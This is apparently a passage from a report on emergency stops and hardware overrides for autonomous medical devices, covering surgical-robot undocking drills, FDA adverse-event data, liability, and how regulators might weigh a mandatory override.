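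Staff should test the stop before they connect the patient. They press it, check that the device stops and stays stopped, then reset it and check that the device runs again. They should follow the manufacturer's procedure, because some devices take several minutes to recover from a full power-off.

Checks before use catch many faults while they are still harmless. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots in an FDA database from 2000 to 2013. Of the 9,382 reports on technical problems, 1,019 concerned faults found before the operation began. Staff postponed only 20 of those operations and switched 2 to surgery without the robot.

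A device's self-test does not replace an inspection by a person. In November 2025, Intuitive sent stop-use letters to hospitals with its da Vinci 5 robot. According to the FDA, a software error had let instrument arms stay in use after they failed a test for bent or misaligned screws, which can later break.

Another recall began in April 2026 and covers 2,781 units of the older da Vinci X and Xi models. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci X and Da Vinci Xi* (2026) concerns six screws in the mount that holds the tube through which an instrument enters the body. If all six break, the mount can come off and the instrument tip may move unexpectedly. Hospitals can keep using the robots, but staff must check the joint by eye and by hand before each procedure. Intuitive's *da Vinci X, Xi Systems Cannula Mount Screws Breakage* reports one serious incident and warns that injuries could range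 from negligible to catastrophic. An emergency stop would not hold a loose mount in place, so the inspection is the main protection.

### Keeping manual treatment ready

The equipment for treating the patient by hand should be in the room before the device starts. For a ventilator, this is a hand-operated bag. For a drug pump, it is a syringe or a second pump with the same drug.

A surgical robot needs more equipment, because staff first have to get it out of the patient, which surgeons call emergency undocking. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, questioned 52 people who work with surgical robots in ten countries. Everyone who voted on the point agreed that the tools for releasing instruments by hand should be immediately accessible. Nearly all agreed that the team should have a laparoscopic instrument, the long-handled kind used in ordinary keyhole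 surgery, to control bleeding.

Backup equipment matters most when one cabinet houses several systems. *Citizen Petition* (2026), which asks the FDA to seek a recall of the da Vinci 5, describes a tower that contains both the vision system and the insufflator, the pump that keeps the abdomen inflated with gas. If the tower loses power, the surgeon can lose the picture, the instruments and the working space at once. An emergency power-off that shuts down the tower would presumably have the same effect. A separate camera and insufflator in the room would let the team continue.

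Hospitals can also prevent some power failures. According to the petition, Intuitive wrote to customers in December 2024 that power fluctuations, such as those during backup generator tests, can interrupt the da Vinci 5 and damage its circuit boards. Intuitive recommended powering the system down daily or using an external uninterruptible power supply.

### Rehearsing the stop and the undocking

Of the 52 people on Ryan and colleagues' panel, 35 had been through at least one emergency undocking, but only 28 worked in a unit with a formal protocol for it. The panel agreed on 37 statements, including these:

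- The surgeon declares the emergency aloud and says which arms have to come off, and the team confirms it.
- If one arm is controlling bleeding, it stays until somebody has controlled the bleeding another way.
- Staff straighten the instruments, free them from the tissue and remove them before they detach the arms.
- Staff move the robot away only after they have detached the arms.
- Other team members prepare for open surgery at the same time.

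If the patient's heart has stopped, or nobody can control the bleeding, the surgeon orders the instruments out immediately. A trained assistant may then open the abdomen before the surgeon has scrubbed.

Nobody has yet tested this set of statements in use. The panel included no scrub or circulating nurses, who would do much of the work, and it did not vote on the overall order of the steps. Ryan and colleagues recommend using the statements to plan local drills, but not yet as a clinical protocol.

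Drills make teams faster. In *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* (Ballas, Cesta and colleagues, 2019), 21 gynaecological surgeons faced a bleeding vessel in a dummy, with other people playing the rest of the team. The surgeons then had training and repeated the exercise about four weeks later. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026) gave six full teams a simulated cardiac arrest and compared their results with those of earlier studies by Patki's and Huser's groups.

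| Study | What the researchers timed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballas and colleagues | Recognising the emergency to opening the abdomen | 139 seconds | 89 seconds |
| Hübler and colleagues | Cardiac arrest to chest compressions | 58 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Hübler and colleagues | Undocking alone | 30 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Patki's group | Time to chest compressions | 101 seconds | 48 seconds |
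| Patki's group | Undocking alone | 86 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Huser's group | Time to chest compressions | 71 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Huser's group | Undocking alone | About 110 seconds | About 40 seconds |

The teams in Hübler and colleagues' study were already quick at undocking and did not get faster at it. They saved time by starting to undock 11 seconds sooner and by working together better. Only two of the six teams switched on the room lights in the first round, while all six did in the last. The last round was unannounced and took place three to five months later, so the improvement lasted. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and some of the gain may have come from repetition or from ordinary work between rounds.

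Teams particularly need to practise the order of tasks. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a programme of 20 simulations in which teams switched from robotic to open prostate surgery. Conversion time fell by 55%, and 70% of the errors involved a lack of task sequence.

Ballas and colleagues' scenario began with bleeding and Hübler and colleagues' with a cardiac arrest, so neither tested what staff do when the robot itself fails. Override drills should include a robot that has lost power with its instruments still holding tissue. In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI*, 7 of 25 staff at a Brazilian hospital had experienced an emergency undocking, mainly because of power failures or an unstable system. Hübler and colleagues' hospital will add the robot exercise to its compulsory yearly resuscitation training,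 which is a reasonable minimum for other hospitals.

### Restarting or converting after a stop

After a stop, the team should first check whether the patient is breathing, whether the patient is bleeding, and what each instrument is holding. Then it has to decide whether to restart the device or finish the treatment without it, which is called converting.

The 2015 consensus bases this decision on the robot's warning lights. After a yellow light, staff can clear the fault by following the on-screen instructions. After a red one, they record the error number and restart. If a severe fault keeps returning, they remove the robot and continue with keyhole or open surgery.

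Restarting a surgical robot often fixes a problem with its system. In *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery*, Ogihara, Omata and colleagues (2024) reviewed 544 chest operations and found four problems with the robot system itself, all of which were cleared by a restart.

However, the petition to the FDA includes reports of failed restarts. After a power cut during one stomach operation, staff tried power cycles, breaker resets and emergency power-offs, then finished without the robot. In another case, an error returned 15 seconds after a restart, and again after staff replaced a cable.

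A team under pressure can easily try one more restart while the patient waits. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergency robotic surgery, recommends agreeing on the troubleshooting steps and the conversion plan in advance. A hospital might allow one restart or five minutes of troubleshooting, whichever ends first, and require immediate conversion if the patient is unstable. If someone pressed the stop because an arm moved on its own, the team should not use that arm again until an engineer has found the cause.

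### Logging and reporting the stop

Somebody should write down who stopped the device, when and why, what it did next, any error number and how the patient responded. The device's log may not be enough. In one report in the petition, staff could not open the system's logs after a hospital power cut. The hospital should also keep the instruments and leave the settings unchanged until the manufacturer or an investigator has examined them.

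If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, US hospitals must report the death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Hospitals can choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, but the manufacturer must report it if a repeat could cause serious harm. The European definition of a serious incident, which Intuitive reproduces in its notice about the screws, includes events that "might have led" to death or serious harm, so a failed emergency stop could count even if the patient was unhurt.

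### What the records show

Alemzadeh and colleagues studied reports from 2000 to 2013 that include 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The robot did not cause all of the deaths and injuries. In 1,104 cases, staff interrupted the operation to restart the system, convert to surgery without the robot, or reschedule. The table lists the problems most relevant to an override, and one report can count in several columns.

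| Problem | Reports | Staff restarted the system | Staff converted | Staff rescheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System errors | 536 | 43% | 62% | 25% |
| Lost or blurred picture | 275 | 19% | 53% | 34% |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 3% | 9% | 2% |

The reports of unintended operation involved 52 injuries and 2 deaths. They include arms that moved without a command, but also instruments that simply did not work, so an emergency stop could have helped in only some of them. (The paper's abstract gives this category a smaller share of all reports, 8.6% instead of 10.1%.)

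Newer figures cover far more operations. Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, found 66,651 reports to the FDA from January 2015 to June 2025, a period with about 15.9 million da Vinci operations. For every 100,000 operations, the FDA received reports of 55 injuries, 3 deaths, 22 conversions and 2 abandoned procedures. Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025), in *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, pooled 25 studies with 3.3 million procedures. Malfunctions of the robot or its instruments occurred in 1.0% of procedures, led to conversion in 0.09% and injured the patient in 0.01%.

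An independent hardware override is meant for faults like the one behind a recent recall. In July 2026 DePuy Synthes told hospitals to quarantine 29 Velys orthopaedic robots. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Velys Enabling Tech RoboticAssist Station* (2026) reports that a fault in the controller's software may move the arm unintentionally while it prepares bone or positions an instrument. The notice does not mention any injuries or describe the robot's emergency stop.

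Failed and accidental stops are hard to find in these records, and Alemzadeh and colleagues have no category for either. Ogihara and colleagues describe two sudden stops that nobody ordered. In one, the robot stopped itself after detecting an abnormal current when the assistant used an electric scalpel. In the other, the robot's power cable came unplugged. In the petition's examples, staff used the emergency power-off to clear a fault, not to halt a dangerous movement, so counting every use of that control would overstate the number of emergencies.

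### Why these reports cannot give a failure rate

To find how often a stop button fails, an analyst needs the number of failures and the total number of presses. A press that works and harms nobody usually produces no report, so the database lacks the total number of presses.

Even the number of failures is incomplete. Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, describes an analysis of Intuitive's own data on 1.8 million procedures with the da Vinci X and Xi in 2022. Surgeons abandoned 70 in 100,000 procedures, more than 30 times the rate Hsieh and Huang calculated from FDA reports. They converted 50 in 100,000, about twice the FDA-based rate. The periods, robot models and definitions differ, but the size of the gap in abandoned procedures suggests that many never reach the FDA database.

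Reporting habits also change. Alemzadeh and colleagues found about 1,000 reports per 100,000 procedures in 2013, up from an average of 550 between 2004 and 2011. But Intuitive had changed its reporting practice in 2012, and the press had become interested in the robot's safety. The rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed fairly constant from 2007.

Comparing models is just as difficult. Hsieh and Huang found that the da Vinci SP, which works through a single opening, had about 30 times the reported injury rate of the X and Xi. But the SP may be used for different operations and patients, and they call for a registry that follows cases from the start. Rowe and Rowe (2026), in *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, counted 46 reports for one joint-replacement robot and 45 for another. Those totals would show equal reliability only if the two robots had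 done similar numbers of operations and hospitals had reported the same share of each robot's problems.

A hospital can do better for its own devices by recording every press, including tests and drills, and whether the device stopped.

### What an override costs to run

Suppose a hospital does 300 operations a year with one robot. In the example below, the team size of six comes from Hübler and colleagues' study. The rate of sudden stops, two in 544 operations, comes from Ogihara and colleagues. The other figures are assumptions.

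| Task | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use | 2 minutes of a nurse's time on 250 days, at $60 an hour | $500 |
| Drills | 24 staff in four teams, two one-hour drills each, at an average of $100 an hour | $4,800 |
| Maintenance | Yearly inspection and replacement parts | $800 |
| Interrupted operations | One unneeded stop of 15 minutes, at $40 a minute for the operating room | $600 |
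| Total | | $6,700, or about $22 per operation |

Drills make up about 70% of the total cost, and the hospital would need most of them anyway to prepare for bleeding and cardiac arrest. Unneeded stops would cost more than the drills only if there were more than eight a year. The total excludes the cost of designing and building the override, and any injuries from unneeded stops.

### Insulin pumps at home

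Someone who wears an insulin pump has to do every task that a hospital divides among a team, sometimes while low glucose makes it hard to think. The wearer should therefore name a helper, such as a partner, parent or teacher, and show that person how to disconnect the pump, how to treat low glucose, and where to find the insulin pens and glucagon. If the pump can send alarms to a second phone, the helper should receive them at night.

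After agreeing on a plan with the diabetes team, the wearer can rehearse by switching to manual mode for a few hours on an ordinary day. They can then see whether the preset rate still suits them and whether they remember how to use the menus. A person who lives alone has no helper at night and depends on the pump's automatic limits and fallback mode.

After a failure, the wearer should note the time and glucose reading, keep the pump and report the problem to the manufacturer. In the United States, they can also report it to the FDA through its MedWatch programme. Voluntary reports about surgical robots are rare, making up only 2% of those Alemzadeh and colleagues studied. If pump wearers are as unlikely to report, many failures at home go unrecorded.

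### Military care, transport and remote surgery

Agler lists FDA work with the US Air Force on closed-loop ventilation and with the Office of Naval Research on automated critical care. In an aircraft or ambulance, noise can drown out an alarm, and one medic may be looking after several patients. If one ventilator fails, the medic needs both hands to ventilate that patient with a bag, and the other patients then depend on their devices alone. The crew should carry a spare ventilator, attach a bag to each patient's equipment before departure and use alarms they can see as well as hear.

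In remote surgery, the surgeon is often hundreds of miles from the patient (Kelly, 2026, *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*). If the connection fails and the robot holds its position, the people beside the patient need their own stop button, the tools to free the instruments and a surgeon who can finish the operation.

The bedside team also needs authority to act. Ryan and colleagues' panel agreed that the team should not start removing instruments until the surgeon at the console tells it to. A remote surgeon can't give that instruction if the connection fails, so before the operation the local and remote teams should agree on a backup telephone line and on how long the local surgeon waits before taking command. After the connection returns, the remote console should stay locked out until the local surgeon hands back control, so that the arms can't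 start moving while someone's hands are among them.

### Who answers for a stop that harms the patient

Several parties may share the liability. Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026), in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, name the surgeon, the hospital, the bedside assistant and the manufacturer, and note that many jurisdictions have no settled precedent. Under general principles of negligence and product liability, the answer depends largely on what went wrong:

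- The manufacturer may be liable if the stop failed or put the device in a dangerous state, or if the warnings were inadequate.
- The hospital may be liable if it skipped maintenance, ignored a recall or did not train its staff.
- The clinician may be liable for an unreasonable decision, such as restarting a device that had just injured the patient or waiting too long to convert.

Keenan and colleagues review 61 US malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021, most of which alleged human error rather than device failure. None of the cases in their table is about an emergency stop, but some are similar. In one, a robot arm that reportedly moved by itself cut a patient's liver during gallbladder surgery. The claim alleged both a malfunction and improper use, and the parties settled for $700,000. In another, a patient bled during kidney surgery, and the claim, which included a failure to convert to open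 surgery, settled for about $1.5 million. In a case where a patient died after a robotic hysterectomy, the verdict assigned 40% of the blame to the surgeon, 40% to a staffing agency and 20% to the hospital.

Under the US Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, patients generally can't use state law to challenge the design of a device that has premarket approval, such as an implanted defibrillator. They generally can if the device was cleared through a 510(k), as most surgical robots were.

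Fear of blame could make a nurse hesitate to press the button. A hospital should therefore state in its written policy that it will support anyone who stops a device because of a reasonable concern, even if the device turns out to have been working properly.

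## Deciding whether regulators should require a hardware override

A rule requiring an independent hardware override on every autonomous medical device would be hard to defend. There is a good case for requiring one on a surgical robot, because its arm can injure someone, a person beside it can press a button, and the patient can usually wait after a stop. The case is weak for an implanted defibrillator, because nobody can reach a button and the patient may need a shock at any moment. Regulators therefore have to decide which devices to cover, what would justify an exemption, and how much of the design to prescribe.

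US agencies are still asking for views. ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, asked in its *RFI for possible directions in autonomous robotic surgery* what safety features autonomous surgical robots should have and which staff must be physically present. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA has asked whether AI agents need additional oversight if they leave people fewer chances to review their actions.

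### Four rules a regulator could write

- A universal rule would require an independent hardware override on every autonomous medical device.
- A threshold rule would require one only above a set risk class or level of autonomy.
- A default rule would require one unless the maker shows that it would not reduce risk.
- A performance rule would require the device to reach a safe state in time after a software fault, and would let the maker choose the means.

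The table shows what each rule would require of three devices. The limits in the last row are examples of what a regulator might set.

| Rule | Surgical robot | Automatic insulin system | Implanted defibrillator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Hard-wired stops for the arms and the cutting current that work when the main computer has frozen | A way to end delivery that bypasses the controller; disconnecting the pump might count, otherwise a switch in the motor circuit | A magnet sensor wired to block the shock circuit directly, so that firmware cannot delay it |
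| Threshold | At US Class III, nothing for most robots; at autonomy level 2, the same stops on the few robots that carry out tasks themselves | At US Class III, nothing for systems that the FDA cleared as Class II; at EU Class III, the same as the universal rule | At Class III, the same as the universal rule |
| Default | The same stops, unless the maker shows that they would add nothing | The same, unless the maker shows that disconnecting the pump works as well | The same, unless the maker shows that the present magnet control works in every relevant fault |
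| Performance | Proof that the tool stops within 2 mm and the current within 0.1 seconds after a software fault | Proof that a software fault cannot deliver more than 1 unit too much in an hour, and that background insulin then resumes | Proof that pacing continues after a software fault and that a clinician can suspend shocks within 5 seconds |

Taken literally, the universal rule covers too much, because the definition that Agler gives includes scan-reading software with nothing to stop.

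The universal rule is also awkward to apply to a real robot. In the kidney experiments by Kilmer and colleagues, an assistant controlled the arms' handheld panel and the cutting tool's power cable. Disabling one program on the panel made the arms ignore all outside commands but keep holding the tools still. Pulling the cable stopped the cutting current immediately. The cable is a hardware override, but the panel works through the arms' own controllers. An inspector would therefore have to reject the panel or make an exception for it, even though an arm that holds still is usually safer than one that goes limp.

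If regulators require an override only above a certain level of risk, they need a way to rank devices, and ranking by FDA class gives odd results. The FDA cleared the first surgical robot, a camera holder called AESOP, as a Class II device in 1993, and Lee and colleagues say this set a precedent for evaluating later robots. Requiring overrides only on Class III devices would therefore exempt most surgical robots in the United States but cover implanted defibrillators, where an override is hardest to fit.

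Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) expect the risk from malfunctions to rise as human oversight falls, which is the best reason for basing the requirement on autonomy instead. Their editorial, *Medical robotics*, introduced the usual levels of autonomy for medical robots. However, a requirement that started at level 2 would exempt 42 of the 49 robots in Lee and colleagues' review, even though the arms of those robots can also move without a command.

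Combining the two measures would avoid the worst of these results. The law firm Katten's summary of the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI describes a possible framework that scales regulatory scrutiny to both a device's clinical significance and its autonomy. The paper discusses how closely the FDA should examine such devices, but not what hardware they need.

The nearest model for a default rule is the European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). Its exceptions include machines on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk. A medical version would need to define "risk" to include the harm from unneeded stops. Otherwise, a ventilator maker could have to fit a control that leaves patients worse off overall.

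A performance rule must be worded precisely enough to test, and *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a hazard analysis of a robot that assists with breast X-rays, offers suitable wording. It gives a high rating to the hazards of the robot not recognising a stop request and of processing one too slowly. For instance, speech recognition might fail, or the program behind the touchscreen might stall. It proposes voice, touchscreen and manual stops, with at least one path that is safety-rated and independent of the user interface, and a channel for stop requests with a guaranteed maximum response time. Either a safety processor or a contactor could meet that requirement.

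### Who has argued for what

Nobody appears to have argued publicly for requiring a hardware override on every autonomous medical device, though several authors want something narrower. Leveson has long argued against replacing hardware backups with software, but as a design principle, not a law for every device. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* for separate safeguards around robots that run on large, general-purpose AI models. Those safeguards could still be software, and their argument is about robots in general.

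A white paper from SAGES (2025), a US society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, calls for regulation as sophisticated as the systems it covers. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* predicts that autonomous chest surgery will need real-time fail-safe mechanisms, because the lungs move with each breath and the great vessels are close by. Neither document proposes a compulsory hardware override.

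The FDA's current approach to closed-loop devices is closest to a performance rule, although its guidance is not binding. European machinery law is a default rule for the devices it covers. *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?* (Singer, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes putting the FDA or surgeons in charge of governing surgical AI. Singer would presumably reject any of the four rules if the FDA wrote it.

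### The case for a mandate

One reason to support a mandate is that nobody can foresee every software fault, especially in a learned controller. An override outside the software works whatever causes the fault, as the hardware protection on the Therac-25's predecessor did.

This is a good argument for independent protection, but not necessarily for a button. SAGES points out that surgical AI guides irreversible actions in real time, leaving no time to cross-check a wrong recommendation. There would be no time to press a button either, so for fast faults the argument supports an automatic limit on force, dose or speed.

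Kim and colleagues, however, argue that robots built on general-purpose models need more than physical constraints, because they also have to interpret open-ended situations. A robot can clip the wrong duct without exceeding any limit on force or speed.

A regulator could also deal with unforeseen faults by not counting unproven software toward a device's safety. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a robot with an onboard obstacle detector that stops it before a collision. The developers kept the detector but left it out of their safety case because they had not established its reliability or independence. The case relied on a light curtain and the layout of the workspace, with the emergency stop as a supplement. A medical regulator that applied the same principle would let a manufacturer use any learned safeguard, but would require the device to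 be acceptably safe without it.

#### Makers may spend too little

A hospital can't tell from the outside how a stop button is wired, so a manufacturer gains few sales by wiring it well. The accidents that good wiring prevents are rare, and patients bear much of the harm. In the United States, patients also have limited ability to sue over the design of a device with premarket approval.

Nobody appears to have surveyed how many devices on sale have an independent override, so it is unknown whether makers spend too little. The parts are cheap compared with a surgical robot, so leaving them out saves little, although the engineering costs more. European law and the standards already require makers to control single faults, including a frozen computer. If some makers do not, stricter inspection might achieve more than a new rule.

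A regulator could also begin by requiring every maker to publish a diagram of the path from the stop control to the motor, pump or energy source. Hospitals could then compare devices before buying, and the regulator would learn how common independent overrides are.

#### One rule is easy to audit

An inspector can check a hardware override by freezing the main computer, pressing the button and seeing whether the arm stops. Checking a performance rule takes longer, because the inspector has to examine stopping distances, user tests and the maker's reasons for choosing its limits. Two inspectors may also disagree about this evidence.

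A hardware override is easy to test, but the test shows only that the circuit works, not that anyone can reach the button in time or that the stopped state is safe. Industrial experience also suggests that a simple rule will need exceptions. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, the electrical standard for machinery generally requires an emergency stop to end with the power off, but allows the power to stay on where this prevents further hazards and the machine monitors that it is standing still. If factories need that exception, operating theatres will too, and an inspector will then have to judge whether each maker's device qualifies.

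Simple rules work best for a single type of device. The FDA's requirement that an operator be able to end a long CT exposure is easy to check because it covers one type of machine with one hazard and an obvious safe state. The FDA could write similar special controls for bone-milling robots without setting rules for insulin pumps.

#### Patients and staff may trust the device more

*Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 50 people who had recently had surgery, is the best available evidence on trust. Of these patients, 56% were quite or extremely willing to have an operation with a semi-autonomous robot, but only 14% were that willing if the robot controlled decisions that could leave them disabled. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to keep a high level of control, and 74% wanted to know how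 the surgeon would fix a system failure. One feared a glitch that "might make it too late for the surgeon to correct".

Wu and colleagues did not ask whether a hardware stop would change participants' minds. All the participants came from one medical centre, and the interviewers began by describing the benefits of such robots, which may have raised the figures. The participants asked for a surgeon in the room who could take over. An override helps the surgeon take over, but a hospital could install one and still assign the surgeon to three rooms at once.

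Trust can also be misplaced. Staff who see a large red button may assume the robot is safe to leave alone, and then watch it less closely. A regulator should therefore treat greater trust as a benefit only if the override has passed tests with real users.

### The case against a mandate

The best-supported objection is that some devices have no safe "off" state. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for continuous oversight of AI systems, treats stopping as a risk decision subject to the same principles as continuing. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) deals with walking robots, whose emergency stop has to run a balancing program instead of cutting the power. Whether the program succeeds depends on what the robot was doing when someone pressed the button, so the developers used simulations to train a monitor that predicts from moment to moment whether the robot could stop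 safely.

A ventilator has a similar problem, since its safe state needs a working valve and a source of gas. However, the objection applies only to a rule that equates an override with cutting power. A rule can require the path to the safe state to bypass the main computer and still let a second, simpler controller deliver fixed breaths. Railways have kept the passenger alarm compulsory but changed what it does. On modern European trains, a driver can override the alarm and take the train out of a tunnel before stopping, because a fire in a tunnel is more dangerous than one in the open.

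A stoppability monitor might also work in surgery. A robot could show a green light when its instruments are free of tissue and a red one when a sudden stop would leave a clamp closed on an artery. The stop button should work whichever light is showing, but the team could use the display to prepare for the effects of a stop.

#### People react too late

Machinery standards already reflect this objection in part. *ARC-2* quotes ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, under which a stop "shall not be applied as a substitute for safeguarding measures". Better electronics can't solve the problem. In Kilmer and colleagues' robot, a watchdog begins a controlled stop within 0.008 seconds after a supervisor shuts down the control program, so nearly all the delay before that stop is human.

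Many faults, though, such as a pump running at twice its set rate, are slow enough for people to act. A mandate would still be useful for these faults, provided it also required automatic limits for the fast ones.

Even in the slower cases, an override that works can fail the people using it if they have no practical way to carry on without the automation. In March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used cutout switches to disconnect the motor that faulty software was using to push the aircraft's nose down. The switches worked, but the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the trim wheel by hand. After they apparently restored power to the motor, the software pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

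*ARC-2* would have a system try a fallback mode and a handover first, then make a controlled stop if the handover takes too long. A breach of a hard safety limit could instead require cutting power immediately, whatever the machine was doing. Cutting power needs care in medicine, because a robot holding a clamp or a patient's weight might do more damage by losing power than by breaching the limit for another second.

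#### Stops can happen when nobody needs one

AJRC (2026) petitioned for a Class I recall, the most serious kind, of the da Vinci 5 over power losses during operations, which it called a "serious and persistent public health risk". A power loss resembles an unintended emergency stop, so the petition is some evidence that unneeded stops can hurt surgical patients.

The power-loss reports that AJRC cites are weaker evidence against a well-designed override, because a good emergency stop leaves the camera picture and the gas supply on. AJRC is also arguing for a recall, and the reports do not show how often a power loss leads to injury. How much weight the objection deserves depends on the numbers set out in the expected-harm test below.

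#### A fixed design may block better ones

*Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* (İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay, 2026) describes a robot small enough to travel through the uterus and remove a polyp or block a fallopian tube. The physician would pause, abort or retrieve it over a wireless link. Wiring a button to its motor would require the robot to trail a cable, so a universal requirement for a hard-wired path would change the whole design or rule it out.

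In this concept, the robot would navigate on its own, but a physician would also have to approve each irreversible step, such as cutting tissue or placing the implant, before the robot took it. For a fast cut, this approval protects the patient better than a stop button.

The robot has not been built, even as a prototype. İnam and colleagues asked ten experts about drawings and a description of it, and the experts considered physician supervision essential. But a physician can't stop the robot if the link to it fails, and a rule ought to cover that case. A performance rule could require the robot to stop by itself when it loses the signal, using a circuit separate from its navigation program. That would protect the patient without requiring a cable.

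#### Small makers would bear the cost

Kelly reports a steady stream of new surgical robots, many of them competing with Intuitive. A rule with a large fixed cost favours the established company, which can spread that cost over more machines. The earlier figure of $150,000 for engineering and testing works out to $7,500 per robot for a maker that sells 20, compared with $300 for one that sells 500. An extra $7,500 is small compared with the price of most surgical robots, but it could end a project to build a cheap device for a rare condition.

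The performance rule could be harder on small companies than a fixed design, although it is meant to be the flexible option. A maker that chooses how to meet the rule has to prove that its method works, and proving a 99% success rate takes about 300 test users. A small company might prefer a rule that requires a relay, two contactors and a test.

A regulator could set a performance requirement and also publish one standard design that counts as meeting it. A small maker could then copy that design, while another maker could prove that a different one is as good. European device law already works much like this through its harmonised standards.

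Exempting small makers altogether would be a mistake, since a frozen computer is as dangerous in a rare device as in a common one. Reducing their paperwork is easier to justify. Agler lists a US precedent, the humanitarian device exemption, which covers devices for conditions affecting fewer than 8,000 patients a year. To qualify, the maker has to show that the probable benefit outweighs the risk.

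Nobody appears to have measured how a hardware override rule would affect prices, the number of companies or the pace of new designs. Such a rule could raise or lower each of them. A clear rule might speed up a small maker's work, because redesigning a robot late in development costs far more than including a stop from the start.

### The expected-harm test

An override reduces harm when it stops a real failure and adds harm when it stops a device that was working properly. A regulator can compare the two by treating the harm from one dangerous failure as one unit:

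Net benefit = (F × a) − (U × r)

Here F is the number of dangerous failures that other safeguards miss, and a is the share of the resulting harm that the override prevents. U is the number of unneeded stops the override adds, and r is the harm from an unneeded stop divided by the harm from a dangerous failure.

Suppose that 10,000 uses bring 2 dangerous failures and 20 unneeded stops, and that the override averts harm in 90% of the failures. It then prevents 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 units of harm. The result depends on how harmful an unneeded stop is:

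| Harm of an unneeded stop, compared with a failure | Harm prevented | Harm added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | 1.0 | Gain of 0.8 |
| 9% | 1.8 | 1.8 | None |
| 20% | 1.8 | 4.0 | Loss of 2.2 |

The 90% figure is generous for a button that someone has to press. If people pressed it in time in only half of the emergencies, the override would prevent 1.0 unit, and the gain in the first row would disappear.

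#### Rewiring a button is different from adding one

Those figures are for a device that previously had no stop. Many surgical robots already have a stop button, so the choice for regulators is whether to let its signal pass through the main software. Rewiring the button to bypass that software helps only in failures that would have disabled the software stop, but it adds few unneeded stops, because staff could already press the button by mistake.

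Suppose that one in four dangerous failures also disables the software stop. That is 0.5 failures per 10,000 uses, and a hardware stop would avert 90% of them, or 0.45 units of harm. Suppose also that broken wires and faulty relays cause one extra stop per 10,000 uses. If that stop does 5% as much harm as a dangerous failure, the net gain is 0.40 units, and at 20% it is still 0.25. Rewiring is worthwhile unless the extra stop does at least 45% as much harm as a dangerous failure. Under these assumptions, requiring an existing stop to be independent is much easier to justify than requiring a stop on a device that has none.

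#### How the reset can change the answer

For an implanted defibrillator, the result depends heavily on how long shocks stay off. Suppose the failure is a series of false shocks, the patient has a dangerous rhythm once every two years on average, and missing that rhythm does 20 times as much harm as the false shocks. If a magnet accidentally suspends shocks for eight hours, the chance of missing a dangerous rhythm is about 0.05%, so the unneeded stop does, on average, about 1% as much harm as the false shocks.

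If shocks instead stayed off until someone noticed at a clinic visit 30 days later, the chance would be about 4% and the relative harm about 82%. A rule that copied the factory requirement for a deliberate reset could therefore make a useful control dangerous.

#### Which numbers are missing

All the inputs above are assumptions. No published study appears to give the four values for any autonomous medical device, and the nearest figures come from surgeon-controlled robots.

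| Input | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures (F) | In the studies pooled by Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, a malfunction injured about 1 patient in 10,000 | How many of those injuries an override could have prevented, and the rate for autonomous devices |
| Share of harm averted (a) | The reliability of the circuit, which a maker can calculate | How often real users notice the fault and act in time |
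| Unneeded stops (U) | Ogihara, Omata and colleagues saw two sudden stops in 544 operations, or about 37 per 10,000 | How many stops an override would add, since neither of those came from someone pressing a button |
| Relative harm (r) | For some devices, how quickly a patient deteriorates without treatment | How often an unneeded stop actually injures a patient |

Because of the gaps in the data, it matters who carries the burden of proof. If an override is required by default, a maker that can't supply the numbers has to fit one. If the regulator has to prove the need first, no override is required when the numbers are missing. For moving machines that can crush or cut, the maker should carry the burden, because it has the test data and because most unneeded stops do little harm if the arm holds its position. For devices that sustain life, requiring a stop by default could be dangerous,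 so a performance rule is the better starting point.

The test also does not account for cost. At the earlier estimate of $22 per operation, 10,000 operations would cost about $220,000. If the net gain is 0.8, that is $275,000 for each unit of harm avoided. Whether that is cheap or expensive depends on how badly a typical dangerous failure hurts the patient, which could range from a bruise to death.

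### A checklist for judging a proposed rule

Reviewers of a draft rule can ask these questions. The third matters most because a rule that forces a device into the wrong state can injure patients even when the hardware works correctly.

1. Does the rule name the devices or hazards it covers, and does it leave out software that has nothing to stop?
2. Does it say which faults the override must survive? The list should include a main computer that has frozen and one that is sending wrong commands.
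3. Does it let the state after a stop, and the way the device resets, vary with the device and the patient?
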